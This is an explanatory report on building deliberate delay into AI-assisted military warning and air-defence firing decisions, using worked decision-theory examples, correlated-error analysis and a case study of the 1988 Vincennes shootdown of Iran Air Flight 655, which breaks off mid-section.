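# Deliberate delay in AI-assisted military warning and firing decisions

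## What does it mean to build delay into a warning system?

Military warning systems collect signals from radars, satellites and other sensors and alert people to attacks that may be minutes away. Many also recommend a response, and some can fire a weapon without waiting for a person. Some warnings are wrong. Deliberate delay is a pause, check or extra step that designers or commanders build into the decision to give people a chance to find the error before they act on it. It is one kind of friction, a broader term for any added step that makes a recommendation harder to act on. A hinged cover over a launch switch is also friction, though it adds hardly any time. The drawback of delay is that a real attack keeps approaching while the defenders wait.

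### From radar contact to launch

Suppose a coastal air defence battery picks up a contact 30 miles away, closing at 6 miles a minute. It could be an attacking aircraft or an airliner with a broken radio.

In the first step, detection, the computer links successive radar echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and heading, because a single echo could come from a bird or the weather. The software or an operator then classifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. One of the main tools is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners do not carry the military codes and equipment breaks. When an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, either the jet's transponder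 or the battery's ability to receive its signal had failed, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The crew therefore also looks at height, speed and route.

The software then ranks the tracks by threat and recommends which weapon to fire at which track. A person with delegated authority approves or refuses. The battery fires only after approval, and the interceptor still has to fly to its target.

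The decision window is the time between learning of a possible threat and the last moment at which acting still works. If the crew must engage the contact before it comes within 10 miles, the contact has 20 miles left to cover, and at 6 miles a minute that takes three and a third minutes:

(30 − 10) ÷ 6 = 3.33 minutes = 200 seconds

The 10-mile limit assumes that the interceptor must hit the aircraft at least 8 miles out and that it averages 24 miles a minute. The interceptor takes 20 seconds to travel 8 miles, and the aircraft covers another 2 miles in that time, so the battery must launch while the aircraft is still 10 miles away. Doubling the aircraft's speed to 12 miles a minute cuts the window by more than half, from 200 seconds to 90, because the aircraft then covers 4 miles during the interceptor's flight and the last launch point moves out to 12 miles. At the original speed, every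 extra 6 miles of detection range adds a minute to the window.

The crew cannot spend the whole 200 seconds thinking. Suppose the computer takes 25 seconds to form a reliable track, classification takes 30, passing the recommendation to the right officer takes 35, and authorisation and launch take 20. These steps use 110 seconds and leave at most 90 for deliberate delay, so a one-minute pause fits. Against the faster aircraft, the same steps already take 20 seconds too long, and any pause would guarantee failure if the aircraft were hostile. Even when a pause fits, a late launch may leave no time for a second interceptor if the first one misses, and other contacts may need the same crew.

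The same subtraction applies to nuclear warning, with missile flight time in place of the aircraft's approach. The time to decide is shortest for a state that keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. In 1983, a Soviet officer under this kind of pressure had to judge whether a satellite report of American missiles was real, and it turned out to be false.

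### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm occurs when a warning system or its crew reports an attack that is not happening, or classes a harmless object as hostile. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down. A missed attack is a real attack that nobody recognises, or that nobody acts on in time. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe one at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody launched an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

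Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed attacks, and vice versa. In an invented example, software gives every track a threat score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert above a set threshold. With the threshold at 60, it flags 50 of every 1,000 harmless tracks and misses 10 of every 100 hostile ones. Raising the threshold to 80 cuts the false alarms from 50 to 10 but increases the missed hostile tracks from 10 to 30. This happens because the scores of the two groups overlap. An attacker who flies like an airliner scores about the same as an airliner that flies oddly, so any threshold misclassifies some tracks.

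To reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, defenders need evidence that helps distinguish real attacks from harmless events, such as a second sensor's view or an answer over the radio. The main reason to consider delay is that some of that evidence takes time to arrive. If nothing new arrives during a pause and nobody re-examines the existing evidence, false alarms remain as likely as before and missed attacks become more likely.

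The value of a warning also depends on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among all the objects or signals a system examines. According to figures cited by Brookings, the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003 included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have produced 41 false alarms. Even if it had caught all nine real attacks, more than four in five of its alerts would have been wrong.

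### Who has to act

A system in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it, while one in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person authorises it. Official terms are similar but don't match these exactly. The 2012 American directive on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, defines them as systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A battery in automatic mode meets that definition even if someone is watching the screen. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" systems. The confusion matters because only an operator-supervised system can fire when the operator does nothing.

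A crew can also hand over identification to the computer. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists separate Patriot settings for engagement (automatic or semi-automatic) and identification (automatic or manual). A crew could therefore keep control of firing while the computer identified everything on the screen. Under later Army rules, which Brookings summarises, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Against ballistic missiles, they typically use automatic mode. The time available to respond to each kind of threat largely explains this difference.

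When software classifies, ranks or recommends but a person formally decides, the software is a decision support system. The person may contribute less than this arrangement implies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence. If the screen labels a coastal contact hostile while its height readings fit a climbing airliner, an officer with this bias trusts the label. The same bias can lead an operator to miss an attack that is plainly visible on the radar because no alert has sounded. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the common objections to military decision support, along with action bias, a pull towards doing something rather than nothing. Automatic mode has a related weakness, since its only human safeguard is someone who watches and intervenes. John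 Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's study of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, wrote that people are very poor at this.

### Five kinds of deliberate delay

The battery in the example has 90 spare seconds, and its designers could spend them in quite different ways.

The simplest form of delay is a timed pause, in which the launch control stays locked for, say, 30 seconds after the recommendation appears. Because the length of the pause is known in advance, it is easy to fit into the time available to respond. Its benefit is less certain, because nothing obliges the crew to use the time.

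A required check is a step the crew must take before firing, such as repeating the IFF query, calling the contact on the civilian distress frequency, or asking another radar site for its readings. The most valuable checks give independent confirmation, which is a second piece of evidence whose errors do not share a cause with those of the first. Two displays fed by one radar do not provide this, even when they agree. Some checks are meant to improve the operator's reasoning. A cognitive forcing function, for example, is a design step that makes users think before they accept advice, for instance by having them record their own judgement before the software shows its own. Checks have no fixed duration, so the designers also have to decide what happens when no answer comes back.

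Requiring a second person's consent brings in someone who may notice what the first person missed, or who has the wider air picture at headquarters. Reaching and briefing that person takes time. If both people look at the same label on the same screen, the second person's consent may add very little evidence.

In semi-automatic mode, the default is not to fire, so the battery holds its fire until somebody orders a launch. This adds few seconds when an officer is ready to decide. The default matters mostly when the officer is unsure, cut off or overwhelmed, because the battery does not fire if time runs out without a decision. An airliner mistaken for an attacker would then survive, but so would a real attacker.

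Last, the crew can take an interim step that it can later undo, such as warning the contact by radio, sending a fighter to look, or moving people into shelters. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without human involvement. Sheltering unnecessarily is a nuisance, but an interceptor cannot be recalled in the same way, so it makes sense to automate warnings sooner than firing. In a 2019 report for the Center for Naval Analyses, Larry Lewis recommends "tactical patience" for uncrewed systems, which means letting the machine move closer for a better look and accepting that the enemy may destroy it. Some steps are harder to undo than they look. A government can stand its missile forces down after an alert, but an adversary may already have reacted.

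Real procedures combine these. A crew might radio a warning to the contact while waiting for a second officer, with the launcher locked by default.

A deliberate delay has a purpose, a known limit and a condition that ends it. Delays caused by slow radios, missing equipment or unclear authority have none of these, and they use up time that could go to deliberate delay. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. Nobody had chosen the resulting inaction, though it could look like restraint. In the worked example, cutting the time spent finding the right officer from 35 seconds to 10 would increase the time available for deliberate delay from 90 seconds to 115. Faster systems can therefore allow a less hurried decision, provided that commanders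 give the saved time to the people deciding instead of simply firing sooner.

### AI in warning, air defence and targeting

As of late 2026, the public evidence of AI in use is strongest for targeting. The American military's main platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources on one display. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, lists the jobs its AI tools perform, including identifying and tracking objects, comparing courses of action, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and both sides in Ukraine use AI for target selection, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). American forces reportedly used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, where they were said to have struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.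 Both institutes say the details are unclear, including, according to RUSI, the degree of human oversight.

RUSI also discusses an American strike on a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data, and treats it as a human error. A required check against recent imagery might have exposed such a mistake, but extra seconds before launch probably would not have.

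The American evidence on missile warning and defence comes largely from plans, tests and requests to industry. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking software to fuse radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts may go to analysts or straight into automated workflows. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield with sensors and interceptors in orbit, had its first large-scale tests by August 2026. These focused on command-and-control software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

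Golden Dome's program manager, General Michael Guetlein, has said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and grow more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also argue that a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. If they are right, any deliberation about those shots has to happen beforehand, when people write and rehearse the rules. American policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Department of War, but does not set an amount of time for that judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days.

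Early decision support systems ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Many newer tools are trained on data instead, a shift that Wood and colleagues describe. A handwritten rule might classify any track above a certain speed and angle of descent as a missile. Engineers can read that rule, work out which friendly aircraft would satisfy it, and add a check for that case. Training adjusts a large number of a learned system's internal values until its outputs fit the training examples, so there is usually no single rule to inspect.

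Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that machine-learning systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators cannot always see the performance fall. Probasco and colleagues are less worried about predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. AI is much less reliable for judging what an unidentified aircraft intends.

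Handwritten rules can also face conditions that their writers did not expect. The Patriot crews of 2003 had prepared for heavy missile attacks but encountered many friendly aircraft, so the old cases still help explain that sort of mismatch. They help less with finding the fault, since a learned system may give no readable reason for its error, and retraining can change its behaviour after testing has finished. This affects which delays are useful. If the coastal battery's classifier has mistaken an airliner for an attacker, and the same model spends a 30-second pause rescoring much the same radar data, it will probably give the same answer, perhaps with the same high confidence, so a radio reply from the cockpit would be more useful.

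## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Waiting makes sense if further evidence could change the decision and that possibility outweighs the risk of losing the chance to fire. The worked example below uses illustrative error rates that describe no real system. Its ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to each hostile one comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which gave that figure for Patriot operations in Iraq in 2003.

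### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of friends. Out of 4,000 friendly objects it flags four. Out of the one hostile object it flags, on average, 0.99. The share of its alarms that are right is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 4) = 0.198

or about 20%. A crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at a friend four times out of five, with a classifier that looks superb on a test sheet. Catching the last 1% of threats would barely move the figure. Halving the false flags, to 0.05% of friends, would raise it to 33%.

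The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an object is hostile are 1 to 4,000. A hostile object is 990 times as likely as a friendly one to set off the alarm (0.99 ÷ 0.001). This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by it gives new odds of 990 to 4,000, or roughly 1 to 4.

Now add a second check, such as a radio call or a look from another kind of sensor. A contact "passes" if it still looks hostile afterwards. Say that 90% of threats pass and 5% of friends do, and that the check's errors have nothing to do with the classifier's. Of the four friends flagged, 0.2 remain on average, and of the 0.99 threats, 0.891 remain:

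0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.2) = 0.817

About 82% of the alarms that pass the second check are therefore correct, whereas most alarms were wrong before it. The check achieves this even though it mistakes a share of friends for threats that is fifty times as large as the classifier's. However, it also rejects a tenth of the threats the classifier caught.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, did this kind of calculation for the American military's joint air and missile defence organisation. Ralston's hypothetical battery had four imperfect ways to identify an aircraft: IFF, visual observation, a system that recognises aircraft without their cooperation, and reports over a data network. If all four pointed to a hostile aircraft, their likelihood ratios multiplied to 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270. With 90% of aircraft friendly, and with the losses Ralston assumed for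 each kind of error, a hostile label needed a ratio above 81, so the strongest combinations were sufficient. With 99% friendly, the threshold rose to 891, which no combination of the four could reach, and the rule that minimised expected loss was never to engage. Ralston then considered further sources of evidence, including seeing the aircraft commit a hostile act, which had a ratio of 8. That would raise 270 to 2,160, but a crew would have to wait for that evidence.

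### Checks that repeat the first mistake

All of this multiplication assumes that, for friendly aircraft, a mistake by the classifier doesn't make a mistake by the check more likely. If the check is the same model scoring the same radar data again, it will confirm all four friendly aircraft as threats along with the 0.99 real ones. The delay then gives the crew no new information, and the share of correct alarms stays at 19.8%.

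*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Reading two different newspapers that rewrote the same wire report would be a better check, but not as good as hearing from two reporters who went to look. Most military checks probably resemble the two newspapers. Ralston points out that reports on a command network may draw on an earlier sighting by the same type of sensor the battery is using.

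The check is much less useful if even a small share of the classifier's false alarms have a cause that also makes the check fail. If a tenth of them do, and the check works normally on the rest, it passes 14.5% of the falsely flagged friends instead of 5%, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 82% to 61%. If half of them do, the share of correct alarms falls to 30%.

Veterinary and medical researchers face the same problem when they combine two diagnostic tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of sheep disease, gives the standard correction. The chance that both tests wrongly flag a healthy animal is the product of their separate error rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the errors go together:

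P(both wrong) = (error rate of test 1 × error rate of test 2) + covariance

In the air defence example, the product of the two error rates is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. When a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause, the covariance is 0.000095, nearly twice the product. Yet the correlation between the two sets of errors across all friendly aircraft would be only about 0.014, which a tester could easily dismiss. The number to measure is how often the check fails on contacts that the classifier has already got wrong. Collecting even 100 such contacts takes about 100,000 friendly tracks.

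Without that much data, designers have to argue that the checks are independent based on how they work. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption of independence only where two tests rest on different biology, such as a visible lesion and a genetic test. The equivalent in air defence would be two checks that rely on different physics or different informants.

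Waiting for a second AI model's answer may add little evidence, because different models can make the same mistakes. The best measurements of shared error among learned systems come from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their mistakes.

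Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. A standard formula converts n correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 in the errors that an automatic checker made on eight answers to the same question. The eight answers therefore carried only as much information as 1.7 independent ones (8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53)). Having a model review its own work doesn't help much either. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images accepted their own errors more readily than errors by other models. Radar classifiers are not language models, and their correlations could be lower, but anyone who proposes a second model as independent confirmation ought to show that they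 are lower.

### The price of the wait

Knowing that a check would help is not enough, because the contact keeps coming while the crew performs it. Six quantities decide the matter:

- p is the chance that the contact is hostile, given the alarm.
- F is the loss from a wrongful shot.
- L is the loss from a missed attack.
- s and f are the shares of threats and of friends that pass the check.
- q is the chance that waiting ruins the interception.

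Assume that firing now would stop a real threat. The crew can fire at once, never fire, or wait and fire only if the contact passes. The expected losses are:

- Fire now: (1 − p)F
- Never fire: pL
- Wait: (1 − p)fF + pL(1 − s + sq)

The last bracket covers the two ways in which a threat gets through after a wait. It may fail the check and look friendly (1 − s), or it may pass the check when the interceptor can no longer reach it (sq). Comparing the options gives two conditions. Waiting beats firing now when

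(1 − p)(1 − f)F > pL(1 − s + sq)

and waiting beats never firing when

pLs(1 − q) > (1 − p)fF

The left side of the first condition is the harm to friends that the check prevents, and the right side is the harm from threats that get through because of the wait. For the second condition to hold, the harm the crew still prevents by stopping threats must be greater than the harm it still causes by shooting friends.

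For the example alarm, p = 0.198, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05. If waiting has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the shot, it is the best option when a missed attack is between about a quarter and 20 times as bad as a wrongful shot. Below that range, never firing is better, and above it, firing at once is better. If a missed attack is five times as bad (L = 5F), the expected loss per alarm is 0.80F for firing at once, 0.99F for never firing and 0.23F for waiting.

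The range shrinks as the wait gets riskier:

| Chance that waiting ruins the shot (q) | Waiting is the best option when L is |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 to 38 times F |
| 0.1 | 0.25 to 20 times F |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 7 times F |
| 0.9 | 2.2 to 4.2 times F |
| 0.95 | never |

Even in the first row, where waiting has no downside, the check is worth performing only if a missed attack is no more than 38 times as bad as a wrongful shot. A contact that fails the check still has a 2.5% chance of being hostile. Above that ratio, a 2.5% chance is enough to justify firing, so the crew would fire whatever the check showed.

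*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies the same structure to medicine, deriving two thresholds for the probability of a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treat at once if it is above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two. For the battery, with L at five times F and q at 0.1, the thresholds are 1.2% and 50%, so the contact at 19.8% falls between them. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) model a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who must either alert a decision-maker to an imminent attack or wait for more signals.

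People who review such a decision later know what the contact was, which distorts their judgement of whether the crew should have waited. They conclude that the crew should have fired immediately if it was hostile and held fire if it was an airliner, so the check looks like wasted time in both cases. Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, measured this distortion in a simulated chemical plant. An operator sees a group of readings freeze because either a network link or a hardware module has failed. The wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which one failed, while the two repairs take about 40 minutes and an hour.

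Ruzbahani's study simulated every available action at thousands of decision points. When the actions were scored with the true cause known, gathering evidence was the best choice in 1.1% to 1.3% of decisions. Ruzbahani then rescored the ambiguous decisions, weighting both possible causes by their probability given what the operator had seen. Gathering evidence was best in 15.5% of these, and in 33.1% in a harder set of cases where the plant had no backup channel. Comparing these percentages with the first ones overstates the increase because they cover only ambiguous decisions, but the new scoring did change whether gathering or acting was better in 15% to 22% of those decisions. Acting immediately was still the best choice most of the time. An inquiry into a shootdown would do better to examine what the crew could have known at each second than to judge whether the outcome was good.

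### Stopping rules and deadlines

The formulas above allow for one check with one answer. Radar evidence usually comes as a stream of readings, and after each one the crew can fire, stand down or wait for the next. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the classic rule for such cases, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester first chooses two tolerable error rates: α, the chance of calling a friend hostile, and β, the chance of calling a threat friendly. These fix two thresholds, approximately

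upper = (1 − β) ÷ α  and  lower = β ÷ (1 − α)

After each reading, the tester multiplies the running likelihood ratio by the new reading's likelihood ratio. The tester declares the contact hostile if the result is above the upper threshold, declares it friendly if the result is below the lower threshold, and otherwise takes another reading.

Suppose each reading looks hostile 70% of the time for a threat and 30% of the time for a friend. A hostile-looking reading multiplies the ratio by 7/3, and a harmless-looking one multiplies it by 3/7. With α at 1% and β at 5%, the thresholds are 95 and about 0.05, so the test ends when hostile-looking readings lead by six or harmless-looking ones lead by four. This takes only a few readings if they are consistent, but more if they are mixed.

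Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. This is a strong argument against fixed pauses, which last equally long for clear and unclear contacts. But the guarantee applies only to the average, and an ambiguous contact can keep the test running for a long time. The test also has no deadline. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) explains that without a deadline, the best policy depends only on the current belief, not on elapsed time, because time already spent cannot be recovered.

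A deadline changes this. Return to the case where L is five times F. If the crew has to choose now, with no more evidence coming, firing is the cheaper choice once the chance of hostility exceeds one in six, or 16.7%. Suppose that further readings of the 70/30 kind cost nothing until the deadline. Another reading is then worth waiting for only if the readings that remain could move the contact across that line:

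| Readings still to come | Keep waiting if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|
| 3 | between 1.5% and 72% |
| 2 | between 3.5% and 52% |
| 1 | between 7.9% and 32% |
| 0 | decide: fire above 16.7%, hold below |

Suppose a contact has a 40% chance of being hostile. With three readings left, it is worth waiting, because three harmless-looking readings would lower that chance to 5%. If only one reading is left, a harmless-looking result would lower it only to 22%, and the crew would still fire, so it should fire now. The thresholds for firing and for holding fire move closer together as readings run out, because the remaining readings can change the estimate less.

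In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu proved that the evidence thresholds for making a decision move closer together as the deadline approaches. Their proof covers a large class of problems, including those where the decision-maker does not know exactly when the deadline is. *Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon* (2017) derives the same contraction for a system that must decide whether to use or discard a resource. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, the thresholds moved together earlier when the deadline was more uncertain, because time might run out at any moment. A crew with an accurate countdown to its last useful launch can therefore wait longer than one that must guess.

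Frazier and Yu's proof requires that missing the deadline be at least as bad as guessing. Otherwise, they note, the range of beliefs in which waiting is best may widen over time. This condition matters for air defence because, in semi-automatic mode, letting the window close has the same result as deciding not to fire. The deadline puts pressure on the decision to fire, but a crew that leans towards "friendly" loses nothing by continuing to watch, unless another contact needs its attention.

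Whether a crew should stop gathering evidence early depends on what it gains by doing so. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests whose only goal is to reach a detection by a fixed time. For readings that follow a bell curve, the best such test waits until the deadline to declare a result. A battery with one contact and one interceptor is close to this situation. A battery that might need a second shot, or that faces several contacts, gains from settling the clear cases quickly.

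### When delay is useless, and when it does harm

The two conditions for waiting can both hold, for some values of the losses, only if

s(1 − q) > f

Waiting is worthwhile only if the share of threats that pass the check and can still be intercepted exceeds the share of friends that pass. If no new evidence can arrive, the check cannot separate threats from friends, so s equals f, the inequality fails, and delay is useless at best. Rescoring the same radar data or asking a second officer who reads the same label therefore does not justify waiting, unless someone notices a detail that the crew had overlooked.

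Waiting for better evidence helps only if it arrives before the decision must be made. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) observes that the most informative evidence about a target, such as imagery, tends to be sparse or slow to arrive. A designer may have to choose between a weak check that can be finished in time and a strong one that cannot.

Delay does harm when q is high. In the coastal battery example, the ordinary steps already took longer than the window for the faster aircraft, so q was 1. Waiting and then firing would stop no attack and still endanger the 5% of friends that pass the check, so it is worse than never firing.

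A fixed delay also does harm when real threats become common. If a raid brought one hostile object for every ten friendly ones, the classifier's alarms would be right 99% of the time. Firing at once would then be better than waiting unless a wrongful shot were about 20 times as bad as a missed attack. A delay that prevents disasters when threats are rare can cause them an hour later if a raid begins, so it needs a rule for when to lift it.

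The least obvious harm comes from a check that people wrongly believe to be independent. If a missed attack and a wrongful shot each carry a loss of F, the crew should hold its fire when the chance that the target is hostile is 20%. But if a second screen repeats the classifier's error and the crew treats it as independent confirmation, the crew will believe that the chance is 82% and shoot. The true chance is still 20%, so the expected loss rises from 0.2F without the check to 0.8F with it.

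### The objection that nobody knows the numbers

A commander could fairly object that none of these quantities is available in combat, and Ralston concedes much of this. Accurate estimates of sensor performance are the most critical input and probably the hardest to get, because performance varies with range, height and angle, and nobody can test every combination. Commanders must also judge how serious each error would be, based on enemy payloads, vulnerable targets and the political consequences of killing friendly forces. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), on automatic target recognition, describes the consequences of such errors as serious but difficult to quantify. The problem is at least as bad in nuclear warning. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, argue that the choice between launching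 before and after impact depends partly on how reliable the warning is, and no country has records of real nuclear attacks from which to estimate that.

The objection rules out calculating the ideal delay to the second, but it matters less for the choice between waiting and firing, because waiting is best across a wide range of values. In the example, with q at 0.1, waiting is best anywhere from L = 0.25F to L = 20F, an eightyfold range. The base rate can also be badly wrong without changing the choice. If a missed attack is between one and five times as bad as a wrongful shot, waiting is best whether there are 1,000 friendly objects per hostile one or 16,000.

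Some experimental evidence supports this tolerance. Ruzbahani trained a decision rule on deliberately distorted probabilities, halving or doubling the weight of the evidence and shifting the prior odds by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. None of these distortions made the rule significantly worse overall than one trained with the true cause known, but treating the likelier cause as certain did harm performance. This is a reason for a warning display to show a rough probability instead of a bare "hostile" label.

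Orders about when to fire imply an estimate of how bad each kind of error would be, even when people refuse to make one. A crew ordered to fire on every such alarm, for example, is acting as if a missed attack were at least four times as bad as a wrongful shot. Ralston argues that all existing rules of engagement contain judgements of this sort, and that writing them down lets people see and dispute them.

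The test s(1 − q) > f is the most robust result because it doesn't depend on the base rate or the losses. Armed forces can use exercises to estimate how often the check confirms a real threat (s), how often it mistakes a friend for a threat (f), and how often waiting loses the chance to fire (q). Those estimates are most likely to fail against an intelligent enemy. Ruzbahani's method assumes that nobody forges or suppresses evidence, but an attacker who learns what the check looks for will try to imitate a friend. If imitation cut s from 0.9 to 0.5, firing at once would become better than waiting when a missed attack was 7 times as bad as a wrongful shot, instead of 20 times.

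## Would a delay have saved Iran Air Flight 655?

On July 3, 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser *Vincennes* obtained permission to fire on an approaching aircraft once it came within 20 miles. When it did, Rogers held fire for about 80 seconds before the *Vincennes* launched two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai with some 290 people aboard. The delay did not save the airliner. Most of the information that reached Rogers during those seconds was either wrong or useless for telling an airliner from an attacker.

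The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team could compare the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar, displays and weapons, and the testimony often differed from the tapes.

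### Why the captain feared waiting

Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) recounts that the *Stark*'s commander had seen the aircraft coming, judged it harmless and held fire. This report counts that as a missed attack. The American military then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to take the first hit. One standing order for the Gulf read: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

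Rogers had more recent reasons to worry. In April, Iranian fighters had flown from the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which airliners also used, during a naval battle with American forces. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there on June 25, and intelligence reports predicted some kind of attack over the July 4 weekend.

There were also reasons for calm. American ships challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times in the month before the shootdown, but the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was on February 2. Investigators found no record of an F-14 bombing a ship. Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, the crew would still have needed to determine whether it was attacking.

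### Seven minutes

That morning Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and one group fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* closed in and opened fire at 06:43 GMT, or 10:13 in Iran. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes behind schedule, and began a normal climb towards 14,000 feet. It stayed inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide, and the *Vincennes* had manoeuvred to within a mile of the corridor's centre line.

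The distances and altitudes below come from the ship's own data.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | On the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar picks up the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator looks for it in the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning, on the military distress frequency |
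| 06:50 | 34 | 6,200 | First warning on the civilian distress frequency; an operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 | Rogers gets permission to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,400 | Reports that the aircraft is descending reach Rogers soon afterwards |
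| 06:54:05 | under 12 | 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Crews had standing instructions to treat every track that came out of Iran as an assumed enemy, so the first label reflected no judgement about this aircraft.

Estimates of how long Captain Rogers had to decide vary. Fogarty estimated that about three minutes 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put it at under five minutes. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute, because he spent most of the time on the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and to keep the other pointing at the boats, the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots that threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

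Rogers wanted to decide before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because he needed room for a second shot if the first missed and the ship's defensive missiles became less effective at shorter range. Iran's Maverick missiles could reach about 13 miles, so an aircraft carrying them could already have hit the ship by the time Rogers turned the key. The airliner would have taken about 95 seconds to cover the last 10 miles, and Rogers would have had to accept that danger the whole time if he had held fire until it passed overhead.

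### What a check at each point would have revealed

The F-14 label came from a misplaced IFF reply. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At about 06:50 the operator in charge of identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 was sending only a Mode III code, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

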